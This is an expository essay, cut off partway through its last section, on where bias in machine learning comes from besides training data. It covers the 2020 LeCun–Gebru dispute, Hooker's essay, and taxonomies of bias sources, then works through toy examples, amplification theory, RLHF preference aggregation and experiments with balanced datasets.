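# Sources of Bias in Machine Learning Beyond the Training Data

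## The question and the terms of the dispute

In machine learning, a program called a model derives its rules from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Companies and public bodies use these models to screen job applicants, read medical scans and identify faces, and many work worse for some groups of people than for others. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) describes two of the best-known cases. Commercial face-analysis programs performed far worse on dark-skinned women, and a risk score used in American criminal justice was more likely to wrongly rate Black defendants as high-risk.

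People usually attribute a model's bias to its training data, meaning the examples and labels from which it learns. For example, a model trained mostly on white faces will work better on white faces than on others. This explanation is often correct, but people also make many other decisions while building and using a model, and any of these might create a new bias or enlarge one already in the data.

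Bias here means a systematic difference between groups in a model's errors or in how it treats or portrays them. It also includes systematically misreading what one group means, for example by its slang. For software that labels photographs, bias is mostly a difference in errors.

### The steps of building a system

Take a picture agency that wants software to tag the people in its photographs by occupation, so that an editor can search for "doctor".

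The agency has to decide what to predict. Nobody can see a medical degree in a photograph, so the label "doctor" will mean something like "a caption writer called this person a doctor". This is a proxy label, a measurable outcome that developers predict in place of the one that matters. One American health-care algorithm, for example, predicted spending in place of illness. If caption writers tend to call a man in scrubs a doctor and a woman in scrubs a nurse, a model that predicts captions perfectly will do the same. Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, a philosophical analysis of the debate, describes a worse, real case: a 2016 study that used identity photographs to predict "criminality". Its label was conviction, which depends on whom the police suspect and whom the courts convict.

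The agency then collects photographs and pays people to label them. The familiar problem of skewed data arises at this stage. About 45 percent of the pictures in ImageNet, a widely used set of 1.2 million labelled images, come from the United States, and only 1 percent come from China and 2.1 percent from India. According to Suresh and Guttag, a classifier trained on ImageNet is significantly worse at recognising a bridegroom when the picture comes from Pakistan or India.

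Software must crop and shrink each photograph and convert it to numbers before a model can use it. The form in which a model encodes its inputs is called its representation. Developers often take the encoder, the part that produces this representation, from an older model. Suppose the older model was trained on few images of headscarves, and its encoder gives a headscarf and a surgical cap nearly the same numbers. Unless the agency changes the encoder, the later steps will have trouble telling the two apart, however many correctly labelled photographs it adds.

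Training then adjusts the model to make some quantity, called the objective, as small or as large as possible. For a classifier, the objective is usually some form of average error over all the training examples, so people count in proportion to how many photographs show them. If women surgeons appear in 1 percent of the photographs, a model can get every one of those photographs wrong and still have an average error of 1 percent.

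The agency now evaluates the model on a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. Dark-skinned women made up 7.4 percent of one common face benchmark, Adience, and 4.4 percent of another, IJB-A. On a benchmark with the lower share, a program that failed on three in ten of these women and on nobody else would still score 98.7 percent. Two versions of a model can also have the same overall score but differ a good deal in how well they work for women, so a team that compares only overall scores may choose the worse version for women without knowing it. VentureBeat's *Study suggests that AI model selection might introduce bias* describes a study that found that variation between subgroups can be crucial information when choosing a model.

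Finally, editors use the "doctor" tag, which comes with a score for how closely a picture resembles past pictures with that caption. An editor may read the score as the probability that the person is a doctor. Fazelpour and Danks (2021), in *Algorithmic bias*, point out that harm can arise when a biased algorithm is used by an unbiased person, when an unbiased algorithm is used by a biased person, or when both are biased. The pictures that editors choose also become next year's captioned photographs.

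### Three meanings of "balanced"

The standard remedy for skewed data is balanced data, but people use "balanced data" to mean three different things. The figures below are invented and describe an agency whose photographs each have one label.

| What is equal | Women: doctors / others | Men: doctors / others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Group sizes | 100 / 900 | 300 / 700 |
| Label rates within groups | 60 / 140 | 300 / 700 |
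| Number of times each label occurs with each group | 300 / 700 | 300 / 700 |

With equal group sizes, a man in these photographs is still three times as likely as a woman to be labeled "doctor", and a model can lower its average error by using this difference. Equal label rates remove that advantage, since 30 percent of each group are doctors, but the model still has only 60 women doctors to learn from, against 300 men. Equal counts solve both problems. When each photograph has one label, equal counts also guarantee equal group sizes and equal label rates. When photographs have several labels, as in most real image collections, equal counts no longer guarantee either.

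Suresh and Guttag use two invented cases to show why this matters. A medical researcher finds that her model misses more heart attacks in women than in men. She adds records of women who had heart attacks, and the model improves. A colleague's hiring model rates women as less suitable than men, so he adds many more women to his data too, but nothing changes. The added examples brought the group sizes closer together, but the problem was in his labels. These were ratings that people had given to past candidates, and the new examples carried the same prejudice as the old ones.

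Whether his problem counts as a "data" problem is partly a matter of definition. Suresh and Guttag classify it as a measurement problem, part of how the data came about. One can equally say that he chose the wrong thing to predict. Because that choice determines what training minimizes, it makes sense to count it as part of the objective and to reserve "training data" for the examples and labels that result.

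### The 2020 exchange

The argument over data became a public quarrel in June 2020. Researchers at Duke University had released PULSE, a program that turns a blurred picture of a face into a sharp one. Many sharp faces shrink to the same blurred picture, so PULSE searches the faces that the image generator StyleGAN can produce for one that matches the blurred picture when shrunk. On June 20 a Twitter user gave it a blurred but easily recognisable photograph of Barack Obama, and it returned a picture of a white man. Brad Wyble, a professor at Penn State, wrote that the image revealed a great deal about the dangers of bias in AI (Synced, 2020).

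Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, replied, "ML systems are biased when data is biased." He said that the generator had learned from mostly white faces, and that the same system trained on faces from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, answered, "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias", and said that researchers from marginalised communities had been explaining this for some time.

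LeCun's position was more careful than his first tweet suggested, which he later blamed on the brevity of the medium, according to VentureBeat's *A deep learning pioneer's teachable moment on AI bias*. Andrey Kurenkov's 2020 account in The Gradient, the fullest record, quotes LeCun as insisting that he was "absolutely *not* making that reduction" and gives his list of five causes of societal bias: the data, the features, the model's architecture, the objective and the way people deploy the model. Engineers used to design a model's features by hand, which brought in their own assumptions. Modern networks learn their features from raw pixels, which in his view leaves data as the primary source of bias. Choosing one standard type of network over another, he wrote, will not make a system intrinsically biased towards people of certain types. He also granted that reusing another model's features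 brings in that model's biases.

Some of the replies were about the meaning of "bias". Charles Isbell, a computer scientist, pointed out that every learning algorithm has an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some patterns over others, without which it could not generalise. LeCun said he had meant the everyday kind. Other replies addressed how bias arises. Yoav Goldberg, who works on language processing, wrote that systems often amplify a small bias in the data, so that their outputs are more biased than their training examples. El Mahdi El Mhamdi argued that the objective alone could change the result. He said that training on the whole American population with squared error would make nearly everyone look white, but that with absolute error more people might look Black. He was right that the objective matters, though in the simplest case he had the direction backwards. If 80 people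 in 100 have the value 0 and 20 have the value 1, the single guess with the least squared error is 0.2, while the guess with the least absolute error is 0, which does not reflect the minority at all.

LeCun's Senegal example proposes an experiment that keeps the system the same and changes the training data. He was very likely right about the outcome, but it would show only that data matter, which nobody in the exchange denied. He also said that the training faces were *mainly* white, yet the system made *everyone* look white. A generator and search procedure that settle on common faces would explain why the outputs were more uniform than the data.

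PULSE's developers themselves blamed racially unbalanced data. *Image Resolution in Black and White*, an item in the newsletter The Batch, reports that accuracy with respect to race ranged from 79 to 90 percent when they trained on a more diverse set of faces. That range suggests that a gap remained. By then the argument was about manners. Critics accused LeCun of lecturing Gebru on her own subject, and he announced that he was leaving Twitter.

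### Hooker's essay

The following year Sara Hooker, a researcher at Google Brain, argued against treating bias as only a data problem in her essay *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"* (Hooker, 2021). She begins with the remedy that view implies, which is to fix the data by collecting more of it or by resampling or reweighting what exists. Resampling and reweighting require developers to know in advance which attributes matter, and to have labels for those attributes and all their proxies. This is seldom feasible for large collections of images or text. Datasets define racial categories inconsistently, and many people find it intrusive to be asked for such information. The data will therefore stay imperfect, and the harm a system does will depend on how the model handles it.

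This is a good reason to study model design, but it does not yet show that design causes any bias. Hooker argues for that separately, starting from the accepted fact that a simple curve and a very flexible one, fitted to the same points, will make different predictions. In choosing an architecture, objective and training settings, a developer favours some model behaviours over others. Nobody disputes that these choices affect a model's accuracy on a test set, and Hooker sees no reason why they should not also affect how unequal its errors are. Standard objectives measure accuracy but not fairness. A developer who improves accuracy, or makes a model smaller or more private, may change its fairness too. Hooker compares this to building a house from a fixed number of bricks, where a bigger living room means smaller rooms elsewhere.

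The harm from a developer's design choices falls mostly on people who are already rare in the data. Real datasets have a few very common features and a long tail of uncommon ones, and Hooker cites experiments in which compressing a model, or training it to protect privacy, disproportionately harmed groups in the tail. Subtler choices, such as when to stop training, also matter. Networks learn rare and difficult features late in training, so stopping early mainly prevents them from learning those features.

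Hooker concedes a good deal to the other side when she writes that the bias in her leading examples comes from over- and under-representation in the data, and that design then makes it worse. This also brings her closer to LeCun than the essay's title suggests. His claim that a standard network has no preference for people of a certain type is compatible with her view, which is in effect that the network favors whatever is common. In a collection of mostly white faces, such a network would still favor white faces. The essay leaves open whether design would produce a gap between groups that were equally common.

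She concludes that changing the design is often easier than collecting complete labels. For instance, comparing a compressed model with the original identifies the examples on which their predictions differ, and a human auditor can start with those without labels for race or sex. She adds that a researcher who believes bias comes from the dataset can treat it as somebody else's responsibility.

### How others have sorted the sources

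Attempts to classify the sources of bias are much older than the dispute. Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, in *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), distinguished three kinds: preexisting bias, which comes from society or the designers; technical bias, which comes from how the system works; and emergent bias, which appears in use. Stinson finds this too coarse and gives the example of Street Bump, a smartphone app that reported potholes to help a city allocate repairs. Wealthier neighbourhoods had more smartphones and so reported more potholes. This bias could be classed as preexisting (wealth was unequal), technical (the app needs a certain kind of phone) or emergent (the users were not the ones the designers expected).

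Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, define bias neutrally, as deviation from a standard, so one system can be biased by a legal standard and unbiased by a statistical one. They name five sources: the training data, the information an algorithm uses or ignores, its processing, its use in a setting it was not meant for, and misinterpretation of its output. They regard most processing bias as deliberate and often useful, as when a setting stops a model from fitting noise. That is fair as statistics, but it does not address Hooker's concern that a choice that helps on average can harm one group more than another.

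Suresh and Guttag's scheme, first circulated in 2019, fits the picture agency best. It lists seven sources of bias in the order of the work. Historical, representation and measurement bias arise while people produce the data. Aggregation bias comes from fitting one model to groups that need different ones. Learning bias, for which they cite Hooker, comes from modelling choices that widen gaps in performance. The last two are evaluation bias and deployment bias. They say the trouble with LeCun's tweet was less that it was false than that it treated data as static and separate from the human decisions that produced it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) extends the scheme to nine sources.

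Stinson separates two questions that the dispute had conflated: where in a system a bias is located, and who is to blame for it. School boards in the Toronto area assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order and then ran short of teachers, so pupils at the end of the alphabet waited two extra weeks. Most of the pupils whose surnames began with Z were Chinese-Canadian. The bias was in the sorting rule, and probably nobody intended it. Correcting the data would not have fixed it, because the surnames were already accurate.

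Researchers still have no agreed vocabulary for bias. *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research* (Jarrahi, Karami and colleagues, 2026) statistically analyzed the topics in the abstracts of 6,520 articles and found that some researchers treat bias as a parameter to tune and others as a social wrong.

### Holding the data fixed

Listing possible sources of bias does not establish which of them matter. The most direct test is to hold the data fixed, change one other thing, and see whether the bias changes. The artist Mario Klingemann tried this during the PULSE affair. According to a report from The Verge, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, he used the same generator and blurred photo of Obama, started the search from different random places, and got more faces that were not white. Because he used only one input picture, his result shows that the search procedure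 can matter, but not how much it usually does.

A cleaner case comes from k-means, a basic method for sorting data into clusters, which Stinson uses to show that an algorithm can disadvantage a group even on artificial data. The method places a chosen number of centres to minimise the total squared distance from each point to its nearest centre. A health service might use it to site two clinics along a road where fifty people live at kilometre 0 and fifty at kilometre 10, all from one community, and four people from another community live at kilometre 30. The method puts the clinics at kilometre 0 and at about kilometre 11.5, so the four travel 18.5 kilometres and everyone else at most 1.5. If the objective is instead to minimise the average squared distance for whichever community has the higher average, the clinics for the same 104 people move to kilometres 5 and 30. The larger community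 then travels 5 kilometres and the smaller one not at all, so the gap is narrower and now favours the smaller community.

By the fixed-data test, then, the objective caused the original gap. But changing only the data also moves the clinics to kilometres 5 and 30. If four more people move to kilometre 30 under the original objective, the total squared distance with one clinic at kilometre 0 and the other in its best place, now about kilometre 12.8, rises from 1,481 to about 2,759. With clinics at kilometres 5 and 30, the total is still 2,500, which is now the lower of the two.

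The gap depended on both the data and the model. It took a very small group and an objective that adds everyone up, and removing either one closed it. When causes combine like this, there is no correct way to divide the blame between them in percentages. This is a reason to be cautious about findings such as one from a Columbia University study, reported by VentureBeat, that biased predictions come *mostly* from unbalanced data. That may well hold for the models and datasets in the study and fail for others. *Faces of Fairness* (2025), which examines software that reads facial expressions, similarly describes how unfair results often persist after developers have dealt with the data, and how skewed data can amplify a bias in the model.

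The clinic example also shows a limit of the test. With eight people at kilometre 30, switching between the two objectives changes nothing, so an experimenter with only that dataset would conclude that the objective is harmless. But a result from fixed data holds only for similar data, and a switch that has no effect on well-balanced data may still have a large effect on skewed data.

In 2020, LeCun recommended equalising how often each category appears during training. Alex Rubinsteyn reasonably replied that this was itself an algorithmic choice. Showing a model each photograph of a woman surgeon five times contributes exactly as much to the total error as showing it once and counting the error five times, although the first sounds like a change to the data and the second like a change to the objective. Researchers who say they kept the data fixed therefore have to specify whether the photographs,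 their labels, and how much each photograph counted all stayed the same.

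## What mathematical proofs show about training objectives

In the clinic example, the people at kilometre 30 did badly because there were so few of them. Hooker's essay left open whether training can also produce a gap between equally common groups, and simple algebra shows that it can. Such a proof establishes that a mechanism exists and under what conditions it operates, but finding out how much of the bias in a real system comes from that mechanism takes measurement.

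### One slope for two groups

Suppose a model has to predict a number y from a number x for two groups of equal size. The true rule is y = 2x in group 1 and y = x in group 2. In both groups x averages zero, but its variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is 4 in group 1 and 1 in group 2. The model does not receive the group as an input, and its predictions must lie on a straight line through zero, so training chooses only the slope, w. Bias here means a difference in error between the two groups.

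The line's error is (2 − w)x in group 1 and (1 − w)x in group 2, so the average squared errors are 4(2 − w)² and (1 − w)². Least squares, the most common objective for such problems, minimises the average of the two. Setting the derivative to zero gives 4(2 − w) + (1 − w) = 0, so w = 1.8. The squared error is then 0.16 in group 1 and 0.64 in group 2, although a separate line for each group would make no errors. The gap is even larger relative to how much y varies in each group, since the line accounts for 99 percent of the variation in group 1 and 36 percent in group 2.

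The slope ends up four times closer to group 1's rule because a wrong slope costs four times as much there. Other training rules give other results on the same data:

| Training rule | Slope | Error, group 1 | Error, group 2 | Average error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smallest average error | 1.8 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Smallest error for the worse-off group | 1.67 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
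| Smallest average error, any curve allowed | varies with x | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Smallest average error, one slope per group | 2 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two rows differ only in the objective, so by the fixed-data test the objective matters. As with the clinics, though, changing the data also closes the gap. If x had a variance of 1 in both groups, the slope would be 1.5 and both errors would be 0.25. The developer could instead keep the variances as they are and collect twice as many examples from group 2, which would move the slope to 1.67. Equal group sizes are therefore not neutral, because group 1 still has more influence on the result.

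The third row tests whether the straight line causes the gap by replacing it with the best single curve. It assumes that x follows a bell curve in each group. A large x then probably comes from group 1, while an x near zero more often comes from group 2, so the best curve predicts almost 2x far from zero and about 1.33x close to it. The curve improves the results for both the average and the worse-off group, but it cannot remove the gap, because x does not identify the group with certainty.

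### A theory of amplification

*An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) analyses a much more general version of this problem. Each example has many features, drawn from bell-shaped distributions whose spread can differ between two groups. Each group has its own true weights, which set how much each feature counts towards the label, and its own level of random noise in the labels. The model is trained by ridge regression, which minimises the average squared error plus a penalty on large weights, equal to a constant, λ, times the sum of the squared weights.

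One measure of bias amplification compares two ways of training. In the first, each group gets its own model, and the difference between the two models' test errors is the expected difficulty disparity. In the second, one model serves both groups, and the difference between its test errors on the two groups is the observed difficulty disparity. The measure is the observed disparity divided by the expected one, so a ratio above 1 means that sharing a model widened the gap. Because the baseline comes from models trained separately on each group's data, it already includes some of the bias in that data, such as the effect of noisier labels for one group.

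The ratio can be misleading. In the example above, the observed disparity is 0.48 and the expected disparity is zero, so the ratio is undefined. With slight noise in the labels, it would be enormous. The ratio can also be 1 when the gap between groups is large. If the penalty were heavy enough to force every slope to zero, the errors would be 16 and 1 whether or not the groups shared a model. Nothing would be amplified, but the model would be useless to both groups and far worse for group 1.

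To study model size, Subramonian and colleagues give the model a chosen number of adjustable parameters, which a fixed random matrix turns into weights on the features. The result is a very simplified version of a neural network with one hidden layer. They let the numbers of examples, features and parameters grow towards infinity in fixed proportions. In that limit, random variation in the sample averages out, and each group's test error approaches a fixed value that one can compute by solving a small set of equations. This error has two parts, one from systematic misfit and one from noise in the labels.

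The theory predicts amplification even when the groups are the same size and the data contain no spurious correlations, which are links between a feature and a label that hold in the training data but are incidental to the task. Bell and Sagun had already observed this in experiments. The theory also predicts when it happens. The ratio is near 1 for very small models. Once a model has more parameters than training examples, the ratio levels off, and making the model bigger does not lower it. It levels off above 1 if there are also more features than examples, and far above 1 if features and examples are about equal in number.

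Between these extremes the curves have sharp peaks. A model with about as many parameters as examples can only just fit every example, including the noise, and its error on new data rises sharply. Separate models reach this point at half the size because each is trained on only half the data. With more features than examples, the ratio therefore dips below 1 when the number of parameters is half the number of examples, and peaks when the two are equal. This pattern is partly an effect of the comparison itself, since the shared model looks good at the dip because the separate models' error is highest there.

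A model that has trained only briefly resembles one trained under a heavy regularisation penalty λ, so Subramonian and colleagues treat λ as one divided by the training time. With a heavy penalty or a short run, the ratio stays near 1, for the reason the zero-slope case illustrates. As training continues, the ratio rises above 1 and levels off in models with more parameters than examples, and it generally falls below 1 in models with fewer. When the two numbers are close, the ratio first falls and then rises, so there may be a best time to stop. These results are compatible with Hooker's point that early stopping keeps networks from learning rare features, because a model that stops early can have a ratio close to 1 and still perform badly for a rare group.

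Sharing one model across groups can also help. Subramonian and colleagues coloured images of handwritten digits red or green at random and trained neural networks to tell whether each digit was below five. They corrupted 5 percent of the red digits' labels and 25 percent of the green ones'. As the theory had predicted, separate networks for each colour differed a lot in their errors, while a shared network did about equally well on both colours. The separate green network had little reliable data to learn from, whereas the shared network also learned from the cleaner red labels.

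Another result is closer to Hooker's concern about minorities. When both groups follow the same true rule but some features vary only in the minority group, the minority's error in some settings stays higher than the majority's no matter how large the model becomes.

It is uncertain how far these results carry over to modern networks. The model is linear, and Subramonian and colleagues point out that random features of this kind often cannot learn even a single standard artificial neuron, so amplification in nonlinear networks may work differently. The mathematics also requires roughly bell-shaped features, no missing features, and nearly complete knowledge of who belongs to which group. Applying the formulas to a hospital's diagnostic model, for example, would require estimating how each group's features vary and how noisy its labels are, which is hardest for small groups. I would trust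 the theory's main qualitative claim, that balanced groups can still get unequal results, but treat the exact locations of the peaks as specific to ridge regression.

### From 60 percent to 98 percent

Chatbots go through preference training, in which the objective more directly influences whose views count. Human raters see two answers to the same question and choose one. A reward model learns to give higher scores to the answers raters prefer, and the language model then trains to produce high-scoring answers. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Bias in preference training means that the answers serve some groups' preferences better than others'.

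Suppose a perfectly representative group of raters compares answers A and B, and 60 percent choose A. Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the odds of choosing A over B are e raised to the difference between their rewards. Here the odds are 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so the fitted difference is ln 1.5, about 0.405.

If the language model only maximised this reward, it would always answer A, however small A's advantage. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) make the same point with a 51 percent majority in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. In practice, developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, the probabilities with which the model gave each answer before preference training. The penalty is a constant, β, times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.

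At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another does not improve the objective, so reward − β ln(new probability / reference probability) must be the same for every answer. The new probability of an answer is therefore proportional to its reference probability times e^(reward/β). If the model originally gave A and B equally often and A's reward is higher by ln 1.5, the new odds of A are 1.5^(1/β). With β = 1, the odds are 1.5 and the model answers A 60 percent of the time. With β = 0.1, they are 1.5¹⁰, about 57.7, and the model answers A about 98 percent of the time.

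The raters were representative and the reward model was exactly right, so skewed data cannot explain the change. The objective amplified the raters' 60 percent majority into near-unanimity.

Whether that is a fault depends on the question. If A is the correct answer to a sum, 98 percent is an improvement on 60. Even on matters of taste, the majority's answer can be defended, because a model that always gives A pleases 60 percent of users, while one that gives A 60 percent of the time pleases only 52 percent (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). But if the 40 percent who prefer B are mostly one group, that group goes from getting its preferred answer 40 percent of the time to about 2 percent, on every question where opinion divides the same way.

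The example so far also assumed that the original model gives A and B equally often. If it instead gives B nine times as often as A, and β stays at 1, the odds of A after training are 1.5 × 1/9, so the model gives the majority's favourite only 14 percent of the time. Xiao and colleagues are most concerned with this bias. In the extreme case, where the original model practically never gives an answer, preference training cannot restore it. They call this preference collapse, and they prove that it happens even with a perfect reward model and under a whole family of alternative penalties. Stopping training early reduces the bias but does not remove it, because the target of training is itself biased.

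To see whether real models start from such lopsided positions, Xiao and colleagues had two small language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, write pairs of answers, and compared the probabilities of the two. One answer was very often overwhelmingly more probable than the other. I think this evidence is weaker than it looks. The probability of a text shrinks with every word, so a long answer is nearly always far less probable than a short one, as Xiao and colleagues themselves suggest. Thousands of different texts can also express the same opinion, so the ratio for two particular texts is a poor measure of how often a model takes each side.

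Their remedy replaces the penalty with a bonus for variety. They prove that using the entropy of the model's answers as the bonus makes the model reproduce the reward model's preferences exactly, so a 60 percent preference stays at 60 percent. But without the reference policy, nothing keeps the model's output close to normal language. OPT-1.3B's perplexity, which is generally lower for more natural text, was over 2,300 with the new objective and about 7 with the old one. A compromise version applies the bonus only to answers that are plausible under the original model. In Llama-2-7B, it cut the mismatch with the reward model from 2.23 to 1.57 on their scale, but perplexity rose from 4.8 to 5.6 and answers became more than twice as long. The outputs also became less varied by the usual measure, even though the method is meant to preserve minority answers.

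### Voting without knowing it

So far the reward model has accurately recorded a single vote between two answers. When there are more answers, and raters disagree for reasons missing from the model's data, it becomes a voting system. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls these missing reasons hidden context. Its hypothetical example is an assistant that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is for low-income students, so training teaches the assistant to mention it less.

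In a hypothetical case, 80 percent of users are well off and lose 1 point of satisfaction when the assistant mentions the grant, while the other 20 percent gain 10 points. Mentioning the grant raises average satisfaction by 1.2 points, but the answer that mentions it loses 80 percent of the comparisons. This happens because a comparison records which answer a rater prefers, but not how much the difference matters to them.

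Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard preference learning ranks answers by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of winning against the other answers. With two answers, this ranking matches majority rule, but with three it can differ. Suppose 60 percent of raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40 percent rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60 percent of the time. B beats A only 40 percent of the time but always beats C, so it wins 70 percent on average and gets the highest reward. Without C, A would come first. Here, showing raters C puts the minority's favourite first, even though people wouldn't normally describe the choice of answers as a decision about whose views count.

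Raters who understand the rule can exploit it. If the 60 percent pretend to like B least, B's average falls to 40 percent and A wins. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* looks for rules that give nobody a reason to lie, and its main example is random dictatorship, which follows one randomly chosen person's preference. With two answers, random dictatorship gives A 60 percent of the time, exactly the split that Xiao and colleagues want to preserve. (*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) leaves aside the problem of estimating preferences and starts from the ones people report.)

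Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda count is not always a bad rule, because it ranks answers by their average value to users whenever disagreement among raters is equally large and equally random for every answer. The Pell Grant example doesn't meet that condition, since opinions about the grant differ far more than opinions about most advice. They also prove that no method can always recover the average from comparisons alone, however many it has. Asking people to rate how much an answer is worth to them would in principle solve this, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

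The researchers propose a more modest method, which shows developers where raters disagree but does not decide whose preferences should prevail. The reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. They tested it on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. The visible text could explain 89% and 77% of the variation in the two halves of the dataset but only 53% in the mixture, so the method did detect the hidden difference.

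*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) restates a theorem by Ge and colleagues about rewards that must be a weighted sum of an answer's features. With the usual training losses, such a reward can rank one answer above another even though every rater prefers the second. This can happen even when different weights would have matched the majority on every pair. An unrestricted Borda count could not make this mistake, so the failure comes from combining the loss with a limited form of reward.

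By contrast, *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports a proof that RLHF does follow majorities when a single rater judges each comparison. It also reports that, as the pool of raters grows, there will almost certainly be cycles in which one majority prefers A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A. No list of scores can represent a cycle, so the scores must contradict at least one of these majorities. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) accordingly predicts two opposite failures from RLHF: averaging may dilute what a large group strongly wants, or it may erase rare but important preferences.

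### How much average welfare can be lost

These examples show that preference training can pick a worse answer, but not how much worse. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure this loss in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. They define distortion as the worst-case ratio between the best average satisfaction any policy could achieve and the average satisfaction a given training method achieves. A distortion of 2 means that users might get, on average, half the satisfaction that the best policy would give them.

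They assume that each person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with that person's own values, each between 0 and 1, and a constant k that sets how reliably people choose what they value more. (They write k as β, but it is unrelated to the penalty above.) If someone picks their least valued answer over their most valued one 1 percent of the time, k is about 4.6.

Some loss is then unavoidable. Suppose 2 percent of users get the full value of 1 from one special answer and nothing from any other, while the remaining 98 percent get nothing from the special answer and 0.0087 from each of the others. The minority nearly always votes for the special answer, and the majority votes against it only slightly more often than not. These effects cancel, so every comparison splits evenly. The special answer is worth about 2.3 times as much on average as any other, but it can't be identified from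 the votes. With one comparison per user and many possible answers, no method can do better than this factor in the worst case. As with the Pell Grant, this is because caring enormously about an answer can raise a person's chance of voting for it only from 50 percent to nearly 100.

A method called Nash learning achieves this best possible guarantee, about 2.34 when k is 4.6. Instead of using scores, it looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in head-to-head votes. RLHF does worse. Its distortion is at least roughly k for large k when there is no penalty for moving away from the original model, and can grow exponentially in k when there is one.

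The exponential case requires specific conditions. A large majority values answer c most and gets a little value from a, while a tiny minority values only b. Raters nearly always compare a or b with c, and both usually lose, but the minority votes for b so consistently that b loses slightly less often than a. The reward model therefore scores b above a. If the original model almost never gives c, and the penalty keeps c rare, training shifts the model toward b, which only the minority values.

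*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, shows how much this depends on raters seeing answers that the model rarely gives. Haghtalab is an author of both papers. In a representative case with capped rewards, they find that distortion grows roughly with k times the logarithm of the mismatch. If some answer were a thousand times more common in the raters' comparisons than in the original model's output, that logarithm would be about 7. With no mismatch, RLHF comes within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee. The paper's lay summary concludes that RLHF does not usually break down simply because users differ.

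Both theorems hold under their own conditions, and which one applies to a particular chatbot depends on where its developers got their comparisons. In the procedure that Xiao and colleagues describe as standard, the model writes both answers itself before preference training starts, which keeps the mismatch small. The mismatch could be larger if developers reuse comparisons of another model's answers, but they would have to measure it to know, since neither proof provides that measurement.

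### Protecting the worst-off group

All of these guarantees concern the average user, so one group can do badly even when the average is good. One alternative is to maximise the satisfaction of the least satisfied group. Gölz and colleagues describe several methods of this kind, including Chakraborty and colleagues' MaxMin-RLHF (2024), which sorts raters into clusters with similar preferences, fits a reward model to each cluster, and trains the language model to maximise the lowest of the resulting rewards.

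In the two-slope example, this objective made the two groups' errors equal and raised the average error from 0.40 to 0.44, which many people would accept. The increase can be much larger. Suppose group 2's labels contain noise that adds 5 to its error whatever the model does. Group 2 then always has the larger error, so the objective depends only on group 2 and is minimized at a slope of 1. Compared with least squares, group 2's error falls from 5.64 to 5 while group 1's rises from 0.16 to 4. The objective also ignores the sizes of the groups. If 99 percent of users want answer A and 1 percent want B, the policy that does best by the worse-off group gives each answer half the time. This satisfies 50 percent of users, while always giving A would satisfy 99 percent.

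Comparing each group's result with the best achievable for that group avoids the first problem, because unavoidable noise no longer counts. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, prove a guarantee of this type for preference training. Their method gives every group on a list, even when the groups overlap, the same worst-case guarantee that Nash learning gives the population as a whole. It does this by varying the answers according to users' groups. If half the users want only A and half want only B, a policy that ignores group membership satisfies half of them, while one that takes it into account can satisfy everyone. When nearly all members of a group share a favourite answer that the policy is free to give, that group's distortion approaches 1, the ideal value.

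Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, simulating one comparison per person. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning. This means, roughly, that the group got 93 percent of the benefit it would have got from its best single mix of coffees, compared with 78 percent under Nash learning.

The method requires each user's group labels, both during training and for every answer, so Hooker's objection that developers seldom have such labels applies fully. Someone must also choose which groups to list, and a group left off the list gets no guarantee of its own. Adding groups to the list requires little extra data, but small groups require a lot. For the same accuracy, a group that makes up 1 percent of users needs about ten times as many comparisons from the whole population as one that makes up 10 percent.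 Serving each group its favourite is harmless when the choice is about coffee, but on a disputed question of fact, the same objective would reward a chatbot for telling each group what it already believes.

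## Experiments that train on balanced data

If skewed data were the whole explanation for bias, a model trained on balanced data would treat groups equally. Researchers have tested this since 2018 on photographs, medical images and recordings of speech. Balancing removed the bias in some cases, reduced it in others and sometimes made no difference. The results are hard to interpret because each study balances something different and researchers can only balance what somebody has labelled.

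### Guessing gender from a model's outputs

In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) ran the best-known of these experiments on two collections of photographs. Each picture in COCO is labeled with whichever of 80 kinds of object appear in it, and each picture in imSitu is labeled with one activity, such as cooking. Women appear cooking in imSitu twice as often as men, and earlier researchers had found that a model trained on it predicted cooking three times as often for women as for men.

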